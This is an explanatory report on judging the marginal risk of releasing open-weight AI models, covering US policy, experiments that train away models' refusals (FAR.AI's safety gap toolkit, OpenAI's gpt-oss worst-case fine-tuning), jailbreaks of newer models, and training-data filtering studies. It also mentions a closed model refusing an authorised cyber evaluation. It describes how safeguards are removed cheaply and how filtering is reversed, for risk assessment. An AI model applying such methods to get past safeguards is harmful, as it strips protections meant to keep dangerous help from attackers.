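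Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes this objection more bluntly, calling marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. In the comments, the author suggests that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter disagrees, giving the example of three developers with independent probabilities of 80%. If these are probabilities of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%. Each developer can then say that its marginal risk is just 3.2 percentage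 points, even though the total risk is very high.

The best reply to this objection is to add an absolute limit. In the example, a regulator could allow a release only if it adds no more than 0.5 percentage points and keeps the total success rate at or below 2.0%. The first five releases would pass and the sixth would not. The marginal limit would still be useful because it would stop a release that raised the rate from 1.0% to 1.8%, which the absolute limit would allow.

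An absolute limit also needs room for error. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin, which should cover testing mistakes, safeguard failures and improvements to a model after its assessment. Companies often leave this margin out. With a margin of 0.3 points below the 2.0% limit, releases would stop after the third.

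Someone has to set the limit, however, and no single developer is well placed to do so. The sixth developer in the example would have to keep its weights private even though it adds the same 0.2 points as the first, and it might reasonably complain. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable. No comparable body sets such a limit for open-weight releases. The total is also hard to estimate, for the same reasons that made marginal risk attractive, but a rough estimate with a wide margin is still better than a rule that leaves it out.

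*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. This is especially important for open weights, because once they are public, lowering the risk depends largely on better defences elsewhere.

### Benefits and defenders' gains

Releasing a model's weights can also help defenders. Security teams can run open-weight models on their own computers to look for flaws and respond to attacks, and can adapt them to their systems. They may get more help from these models than from a guarded service that refuses to write exploits. Estimates of marginal risk should include these gains because they change how often attacks succeed.

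Suppose the released weights would raise attackers' success rate from 2.8% to 3.0% if defenders did nothing, but defenders use the same weights to repair enough flaws to bring the rate down to 2.6%. The release has then reduced the risk by 0.2 percentage points, although it also helped attackers. But if defenders could have made the same repairs with the older open-weight model, the rate without the release would have been below 2.8%, and the repairs would not count as a benefit of the release.

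Timing also matters because attackers can use new weights the day they become available, while a hospital may take months to install a security fix. Tse and colleagues say the net effect depends on whether defences improve faster than the models and attackers' access to them. Gains against one harm also do not offset another. For example, better software security does not help someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image.

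Open-weight models also have benefits unrelated to reducing misuse. Researchers can study their inner workings, hospitals can use them without sending patient records to another company, and developers can adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. The judgement is harder for more capable models. Kapoor and colleagues say that their method cannot be used to make this judgement, because it provides no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not count what society loses when a developer keeps its weights private.

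Whoever judges a release should measure its risks and benefits against the same baseline. Otherwise, a developer could make almost any release look good by comparing its risks with those of the best existing open-weight model and its benefits with those of web search. An older open-weight model that already gives attackers most of what they want probably gives researchers much of what they want too.

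### The US position

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The NTIA assessed marginal risk and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence so that it could act if the risks grew. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

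Current policy favours American open-weight models more actively. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that allows the government to examine certain AI models in the 30 days before their release. In August the White House showed AI companies a framework for these tests, which are voluntary and cover closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework exempts American open-weight models. According to Xinhua, open-weight models might still be reviewed if they make a leap in capability. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell what baseline it uses, if any.

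A marginal-risk argument for the exemption would be that if strong Chinese weights are already public, a slightly better American release may add little for attackers, like the 0.2 points in the example. But this depends on the release, and a general exemption removes one occasion for checking. It also leaves the government with less information about how the total risk is changing.

Congress has been more concerned with who uses Chinese models. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Star (2026). In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, and called for a competitive American alternative.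 The committees warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) describes their concern that removing the models later would take years.

American companies might reduce the risks to themselves and their customers by replacing Chinese weights with American ones. This would barely change the baseline for misuse, because criminals could still download the Chinese weights. If the American weights were more capable and also public, criminals could use those too.

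## Experiments that remove the safeguards stored in the weights

Anyone who downloads a model to get harmful help has a reason to remove its refusals, so the worst-case configuration of an open-weight model usually has none. To find out how much safety depended on the refusals, an evaluator can test the weights as the developer would release them, then train the refusals away in a private copy and repeat the tests with the same prompts, tools and settings. Any difference beyond chance variation comes from the change to the weights.

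Removing safeguards from a model's weights is a less precise ablation than deleting lines from a system prompt. Refusals and knowledge share the same weights, so removing the refusals can also damage the model's skills. The evaluator therefore has to measure both how often the altered model complies with harmful requests and how good its answers are.

Like Tse and colleagues, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning. Developers have often stopped after the first test. FAR.AI reviewed their public documents in 2025 and found no sign that Meta or Alibaba had tested their Llama and Qwen models with the safeguards removed. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations.

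### The safety gap and its formula

FAR.AI published *The Safety Gap Toolkit* in July 2025 to make such tests easier. This free software removes a model's refusals and compares the model before and after. The safety gap is the difference in a model's ability to give accurate, practical instructions in response to harmful requests with and without its safeguards.

The most direct test would give the model realistic dangerous requests and compare its answers with correct answers written by experts. FAR.AI did not know of any such test, and publishing one could help attackers. The toolkit instead combines two measurements that are easier to make.

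The toolkit measures accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge that a weapon-maker would need. The toolkit records which of the four options the model rates most probable, so it gets an answer even from a model that would refuse to give one.

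It measures compliance with 1,111 open-ended harmful requests, which FAR.AI generated with a language model. Another model judges whether each response complied or refused.

Let *a* be the share of multiple-choice questions the model answers correctly and *c* the share of harmful requests it complies with. The toolkit estimates usable dangerous capability as *a* × *c*. If the subscript 0 stands for the released model and 1 for the copy without refusals, the safety gap is:

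*G* = *a*₁*c*₁ − *a*₀*c*₀

Suppose a released model answers 70% of the questions correctly and complies with 10% of the harmful requests. Its score is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. Without its refusals, it answers 68% correctly and complies with 90% of the requests, which gives 0.68 × 0.90 = 0.612. The safety gap is 0.612 − 0.07 = 0.542. The small loss of accuracy has little effect on the gap, which would have been 0.56 if accuracy had stayed at 70%.

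An evaluator who tested only the released model would have reported 0.07, about a ninth of what an attacker could get from it. The gap between the scores with and without refusals shows how much of the released model's apparent safety came from refusals that an attacker can remove, but it does not measure how dangerous the model is. A model that scored 0.60 as released and 0.612 without refusals would have a gap of only 0.012, yet it would be just as dangerous in an attacker's hands as the first model. Whoever decides on a release should therefore look mainly at the score without refusals.

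### A gap that widens with size

FAR.AI tested models from Meta's Llama-3 family and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the refusals had little effect on accuracy but raised compliance. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%.

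As a result, most of the released Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. The 70-billion-weight model was an exception because it complied much more often than the others. Without refusals, the larger models scored higher, so the gap widened with model size. The Qwen models followed the same pattern.

The gap widened with model size mainly because larger models answered more accurately when they complied. Their refusals were no weaker. If removing the refusals raised compliance from 5% to 95% in every model, the gap would be about 0.50 for a model with 55% accuracy and about 0.77 for one with 85% accuracy. A developer that tests larger and larger models only with refusals on could therefore see the same reassuring score each time while the capability that the refusals hide grows.

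The result for the largest model is less certain than the rest. FAR.AI's hardware could not run the toolkit's removal methods on the 405-billion-weight Llama, so the researchers altered a compressed copy separately. Both model families date from 2024 and had fairly basic safety training, and FAR.AI says it would need to test more families before calling the pattern general.

### How much the estimate can be trusted

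Multiplying accuracy by compliance assumes that the two are unrelated, so that a model is as likely to know the answer to a request it refuses as to one it accepts. That may be false, because refusal training might be most effective on the topics the model knows best.

To find the possible error for the invented model, suppose both rates are measured on the same 100 requests. The released model can correctly answer 70 and complies with 10. It gives 10 useful answers if it can correctly answer all 10 of those, and none if it complies only with requests it can't answer correctly. The altered model can correctly answer 68 and refuses 10, so it gives between 58 and 68 useful answers. The true gap is therefore between 0.48 and 0.68, compared with the formula's 0.542. The estimate is rough, but the gap is large however the two rates are related.

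A bigger problem is that the toolkit measures accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions but compliance on harmful open-ended ones. The formula overstates the danger if a model is worse at answering the harmful questions, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* acknowledges.

Guessing also inflates the scores. A model that knows nothing picks the right option a quarter of the time, so if it never refuses, the formula gives it a score of 0.25. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, 55% accuracy means it knows 40% of the answers, and 85% means it knows 80%. The largest Llama model would then know twice as much as the smallest, a bigger difference than the raw scores suggest. The same correction reduces the gap in the invented example from 0.542 to 0.456.

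A high multiple-choice score is also weak evidence that a model could guide a novice through an experiment, because choosing the right option is easier than helping someone in a laboratory. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss and several other models on a multiple-choice test of practical biology knowledge, all of them scored above 63%, the 80th percentile among PhD-level experts. On an open-ended test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, none of them reached the median expert's score of 42%.

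Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage caused by removing a model's refusals. FAR.AI asked its altered models ordinary trivia questions and had another model rate the answers. After fine-tuning, the ratings typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, although multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The loss was smaller in larger models. Another removal method left answer quality about the same, so an evaluator who tried only fine-tuning might have thought the loss unavoidable.

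Compliance can be hard to score as yes or no. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, describes responses that open with a refusal and then supply everything the user asked for. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that jailbreaks often made the Chinese open-weight model's answers less detailed. If a model complies more often but gives less helpful answers, multiplying its compliance rate by its original accuracy would overstate the danger. For a release decision, evaluators should grade complete answers to realistic tasks after removing the refusals and use this formula only for a quick first estimate.

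### How durable refusal training is

Toh and Jain describe a series of experiments since 2023 in which researchers removed refusals cheaply. In one, a team undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing. The score without refusals matters more because many people can afford to remove them. Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model for its customers may weaken them by accident.

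Closed models also have this weakness if their developers let customers fine-tune them. Toh and Jain cite researchers who used a fine-tuning service to remove a closed model's protections.

Removing safeguards remained cheap for a much newer model, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Researchers from several institutions published an evaluation of it in April 2026. According to one secondary account, Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, altering the model took under $500 of computing. Another, *Automated draft from LLL*, reports that about ten hours of work cut refusals from 100% to 5% while the model kept its core capabilities.

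CTC Sentinel is more sceptical about the largest models. It says that removing their refusals is uncertain to work and that the altered model performs worse in many cases. These findings are compatible, since the result may depend on the tester's skill and care. An evaluator should therefore assume that a determined group can remove the refusals with little loss of the model's abilities, unless tests on that model show otherwise.

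Researchers are also developing safeguards meant to resist later training. Tse and colleagues report that current ones typically fail against the full range of changes a user can make to the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their robustness is still hard to measure. A developer that claims its safeguard is durable needs to show that capable people tried several ways of removing it without success, since one failed attempt may only mean that the tester chose a poor method.

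### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Removing refusals gives an attacker access to the knowledge already in the model. A richer attacker could also train the model to be better at dangerous tasks. OpenAI tested both possibilities before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for misuse in biology and cybersecurity.

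OpenAI assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and more than a million dollars to spend on computing. This adversary could do a lot of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used its best internal training methods, which few real attackers would have.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered model would reach "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also wanted to know how much the release would add to what people could already do with open-weight models.

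The researchers first made a version that refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests. They then trained it further for biology, with access to a web browser, and trained a separate version for cybersecurity.

The comparison models were three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The version of o3 tested had no refusals for biology, to represent what an attacker might get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a task into harmless parts. The table shows the results of the four internal biology tests.

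| Test | Task | Expert scores | Result for gpt-oss-120b after misuse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, and too close to the open-weight rivals to separate |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn by working in the field | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus answer) | Between the two expert scores, one point above o3 and similar to Kimi K2 |
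| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (upper baseline) | Below both expert scores, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished procedures that experts had used themselves | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts, clearly above the open-weight rivals |

The altered model scored below o3 on all these tests except tacit knowledge, where it led by one point. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, ran four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI notes that the browsing software used for DeepSeek R1 made the comparison with that model less certain. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests, but OpenAI ran a follow-up itself and found them competitive with the altered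 gpt-oss.

The cybersecurity tests included capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into deliberately flawed software to find hidden text. On the professional-level challenges, the altered model scored three points below o3. The researchers also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to carry out several steps in sequence, and every model scored 0% without hints.

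OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after the misuse training. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

### Where the gains came from

The misuse training combined several changes, so the final scores alone do not isolate the effect of removing the refusals. In biology, removing them had the clearest effect on the long-form questions, where the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer. The other three internal tests consist mostly of harmless questions, which the released model already answered, so removing its refusals could not raise those scores much.

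Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the loss of refusals and browsing. Extra biological skill seems to have mattered less. Even after training aimed at errors in laboratory procedures, the model was worse than the experts at finding them.

The released model without a browser and the altered model with one differ in both their weights and their surrounding components. Comparing them suits a worst-case test, but an evaluator who wants to isolate the contribution of the weights has to give every version the same browser.

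In cybersecurity, by contrast, the released gpt-oss had never refused the tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing added almost nothing. The altered model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and found helpful information in only 4%. The extra training seemed to raise the score on professional challenges slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The researchers also tried training the model on another model's successful solutions and having it choose among several next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts would help, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. They thought a well-funded attacker might manage this when searching public code for flaws, but that so many attempts on a live system would risk discovery.

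On these tasks, gpt-oss had almost no safety gap because it was limited by its capabilities rather than its refusals. Most of its failures were for reasons not specific to cybersecurity, such as wasting time on slow operations, mishandling its tools and giving up on promising approaches. Developers try to fix these faults in every new model for commercial reasons, so a later model could become much better at cyberattacks without anyone training it for them.

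### Weaknesses of the study

OpenAI did not give competing open-weight models the misuse training it gave gpt-oss, and it ran most of its own comparisons without giving those models a browser. The study therefore probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, but this does not undermine OpenAI's conclusion that the marginal risk was small.

Other weaknesses could have made gpt-oss itself look less capable than it was. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets, which covered some skills well and left others out. Their cyber training included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. A better-equipped attacker might have made the model more capable, which matters most for the finding that it stayed below High.

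Some of the results were also too noisy to tell the models apart. The margins of error on several tests were a few percentage points wide, about as large as gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek R1 in SecureBio's tests. Most of the biology questions were harmless substitutes for real weapons work, so even a precise score would leave doubt about how much the model could help an attacker.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes from the study that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological risk. The 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* instead emphasises that the "net new harm" is limited. Both are fair readings of a small increase, but OpenAI did not publish the limit that would determine whether the increase was acceptable.

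### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its methods: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to OpenAI, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. For example, it added training material on laboratory errors and built TroubleshootingBench because ProtocolQA's procedures were already online.

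OpenAI also explained why it rejected the other three urgent recommendations. It expected little benefit from rerunning every test with a scaffold that picks the best of several attempts. It kept ProtocolQA, which a reviewer had wanted to drop as unrealistic, because no other test gave the same information. It declined to further compare refusals in open and closed models because closed models rarely refused its harmless test questions.

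METR (2025) published its own account of the review. It had made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI said it adopted 9 of them, but METR's table adds up to 8. OpenAI adopted 5 of METR's 7 suggestions for drawing more capability out of the model, but only 2 of its 6 suggestions for additional tests.

METR's most important remaining concern was about OpenAI's internal thresholds for High biological capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set them in advance, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. The earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests but ProtocolQA, so a decision about whether a model counted as High could depend heavily on that one test and on where OpenAI set its thresholds. Outsiders can check whether gpt-oss scored below the experts, but not whether it scored below OpenAI's thresholds.

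The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its report. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study. METR's experts criticized the method but did not repeat the experiment, so the review offers some reassurance about how OpenAI tested the model but little about whether another team would have got the same scores.

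### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since August 2025, especially in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, put their lag behind the best closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The institute made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

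Refusals hardly interfered with these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated attempts. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

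If a released model never refuses, its safety gap is close to zero however capable it is. The gap in cybersecurity is small for both gpt-oss and GLM-5.2, but gpt-oss had limited ability, while GLM-5.2 is much more capable and almost never refuses these tasks.

The strongest open-weight models improved again later in the year. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, according to CAISI. Moonshot published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the new Kimi model matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new cyber ranges and did not refuse any tasks, although neither model completed the hardest range. These ranges differ from OpenAI's, so the scores are not directly comparable.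 However, in 2025 no model in OpenAI's study completed any range unaided.

In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with an attack. After they bypassed its safeguards, it complied with up to 99.4%.

OpenAI's findings about gpt-oss are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous current open-weight models are. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. The newer government tests do not fill the gap, because CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Omitting this test may matter little for exploit development, since GLM-5.2 did not refuse, but it could matter a lot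 in biology, because the model refused some sensitive questions and CAISI's safeguard test did not check whether its answers were accurate. Measuring the danger would require a study like OpenAI's on the newer models, in which competing models receive the same misuse training and the thresholds are published before the results.

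## Experiments that change the data

Training away a model's refusals gives an attacker access only to what the model has already learned, so the attacker gains less if the training data never included dangerous material. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* therefore counts data filtering among the most important ways to reduce the risk of releasing weights. But a document in the prompt can supply what the developer left out, so evaluators need to test the effects of both training data and data supplied at run time.

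### Leaving knowledge out of training

For *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI and its partners trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same architecture and amount of training, but the researchers removed different amounts of text about dangerous biology from each model's training data.

The filter had two stages. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on biology that could matter for weapons, and the first stage kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of the text. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the rest and removed the documents it rated unsafe, so advice about covering coughs could be kept even if it mentioned pathogens. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped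 the classifier and removed everything the word list caught, about 8% of the pre-training documents, many of them harmless.

The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, which FAR.AI's toolkit also uses. The unfiltered model answered about 50% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version that did not show the answer options. Filtering did not lower their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and language. Since only the data had changed, the experiment is good evidence that filtering can keep knowledge out of the weights, at least in fairly small models that answer short questions.

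OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. The company had cut several biology datasets to about half their size for gpt-oss, but not for its closed model o4-mini. The two models scored about the same on general tests, so Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better in biology. They removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training they had used on gpt-oss and compared the two. gpt-oss's biology scores were in line with its general ability, and cutting the data seemed to have made no substantial difference.

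Both results can be true, because halving a dataset is very different from removing it. The same fact often appears in several training documents. If a fact appears in *k* documents and a developer drops each document with a probability of one half, the fact disappears with probability (1/2)^*k*, which is 50% for a fact in one document but only about 0.1% for a fact in ten. Most of what a textbook covers would remain, in fewer copies. EleutherAI tried to remove every copy and accepted the loss of many harmless documents.

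The models and tests also differed. The larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many weights as EleutherAI's. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. EleutherAI mostly tested knowledge of facts, while several of OpenAI's tests required finding errors in laboratory procedures, which a model can partly do by reasoning.

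OpenAI's comparison is also weaker as an experiment. Its two models differed in more than their biology data, so nobody knows how gpt-oss would have scored with the full datasets. If it would have beaten o4-mini in biology, halving the data had an effect that the comparison could not detect. OpenAI had also run a separate filter for hazardous content, which the comparison does little to test. The result is a reason to doubt mild data reductions in large models, but not thorough filtering. Wallace and colleagues drew one reassuring conclusion from it, which is that an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology if the missing half mattered so little.

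### Teaching the model what it missed

An attacker can try to reverse the filtering by fine-tuning the model on the subject that was filtered out. EleutherAI tested this with up to 305 million tokens of biology text across 10,000 training steps. Safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within several hundred steps. According to O'Brien (2026), who led the study, the filtered models learned some biology but still performed well below the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly weakened the post-training safeguards that EleutherAI tested for comparison.

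Ten thousand steps is still a small amount of computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 and that reversing the filtering costs under $100. The second figure is the price of EleutherAI's longest attack, which did not close the whole gap, and it leaves out the cost of the text. EleutherAI notes that the WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and expects that good training material on real weapons would be harder to get. The protection may therefore depend more on the scarcity of the data than on the price of computing.

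Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, a case where the data is not scarce. These models learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences, much as chat models learn to predict words. They could help someone design a dangerous virus, and developers usually publish the weights. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on data from which they had removed viral proteins and, in some versions, close relatives of those proteins.

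Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies that found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion weights. Fine-tuning on the missing viral families restored the lost performance. Larger models needed more computing for this, but even the largest needed less than $80 worth. Most of the sequences are in public databases, so an attacker would not have to pay much for data either.

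Harmless fine-tuning also had more effect than in EleutherAI's experiment. Training the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The model learned a skill from these measurements that carried over to viruses, which it would not have learned from encyclopedia articles. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained between the two. An evaluator who fine-tunes only on unrelated text may miss this kind of recovery.

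Developers could also make the knowledge harder to learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed text for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

One experiment measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring a filtered model back to the level of an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion weights, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering plus suppression, about 20 times as much. In the smallest model, with 113 million weights, suppression only tripled the amount. The larger gain in the larger model is promising, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text in the model's pre-training. A developer should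 report how much text an attack requires as well as the improvement over an older method, since 20 times a very small amount may still be small.

### Supplying the knowledge at run time

An attacker may not need to change the weights if they can give the model the information that filtering removed. EleutherAI wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers. In the "closed-book" test, a model saw only the question. In the "open-book" test, it also saw the summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as the unfiltered one did, because they could still read and use facts they had not learned in training.

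EleutherAI also combined filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. These models resisted answering even when given the summaries. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the summaries, all the defences failed.

The open-book test shows that filtered models can use dangerous information, but not that they add much to it. EleutherAI designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the summary, and such a person does not need a model. The 2025 study similarly argued in a footnote that if attackers can search for the information, they can use the search tool themselves.

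O'Brien now thinks this was a mistake, based too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. O'Brien can program without help, but still gets much more done by having AI agents run experiments around the clock. An attacker who already has the documents could likewise benefit from a model that plans and carries out the work. O'Brien also worries that the study was too optimistic, and that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution when it is insufficient by itself for open weights.

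### A two-by-two test

To separate the effects of training data and run-time data, an evaluator can train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then test each with and without relevant documents. Let *U*₀ and *U*₁ be the unfiltered model's scores without and with the documents, and *F*₀ and *F*₁ the filtered model's. Filtering lowers the score by *U*₀ − *F*₀ without the documents and by *U*₁ − *F*₁ with them. If the second difference is much smaller than the first, the documents cancel most of the protection from filtering.

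The table gives three invented sets of results, as the share of dangerous tasks a model completes.

| Where the protection lies | Unfiltered, no documents (*U*₀) | Unfiltered, with documents (*U*₁) | Filtered, no documents (*F*₀) | Filtered, with documents (*F*₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | 60% | 80% | 30% | 35% |
| In the control of information | 60% | 80% | 30% | 78% |
| In neither | 60% | 62% | 57% | 59% |

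In the first row, the filtered model performs poorly even with the documents, so the protection is in the weights. In the second, filtering lowers the score by 30 percentage points without the documents but by only 2 points with them, so the filtered model is safe only while it has no access to them. In the third, neither filtering nor providing the documents makes much difference, because the model completes the tasks using general skill.

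EleutherAI's filtered models fit the second row. Adding circuit breaking moved them towards the first row, but only until the researchers fine-tuned them. For a release decision, the four scores should therefore be measured again after fine-tuning, with as much training as the relevant attacker could afford.

The comparison works only if the rest of the system, including the tools and instructions, is the same in all four versions. The evaluator should also remove refusals from both models, since a refusal could look like missing knowledge. The documents should be ones the attacker could realistically find. EleutherAI gave its models the exact passage they needed, which makes the task easier than searching a large collection for it. A fifth score, for people who have the documents but no model, would show how much the model adds.

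The second row has different consequences for hosted and published models. A company that hosts a model can keep dangerous papers out of its search results and block uploads of them. Once it publishes the weights, only the journals and databases that store the papers can control access to them. Maiwald and colleagues suggest restricting access to the data needed for dangerous tasks. Their models seemed to need examples from a viral family to predict it well, which makes such restrictions more promising. But restrictions can do little about material that is already public.

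### Which harms filtering can reduce

Filtering works best when a harm requires precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data. Protocols for making pathogens are good candidates for filtering. In the experiments on protein models with 650 million weights, removing all viral proteins and their relatives cut 4.8% of the database. Removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans cut 0.11% and produced almost two thirds of the effect.

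Filtering out one subject can still make a model worse at neighbouring ones. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medicine without adding suppression, their largest model became noticeably worse at biology questions but hardly changed on general ones. A narrower filter would preserve more of the model's biology knowledge, but Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering whole fields of science gives more durable protection than filtering niche topics. Developers may therefore have to give up some legitimate uses to get lasting protection. Tests on small models also cannot rule out that much larger ones will work out the missing facts from the remaining data.

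Filtering training data does much less to reduce a model's willingness to cause harm. EleutherAI examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models, and a few examples in the prompt could still bring out the unwanted behaviour. EleutherAI suspects this is because a model needs no rare facts to write an insult or agree to a harmful request.

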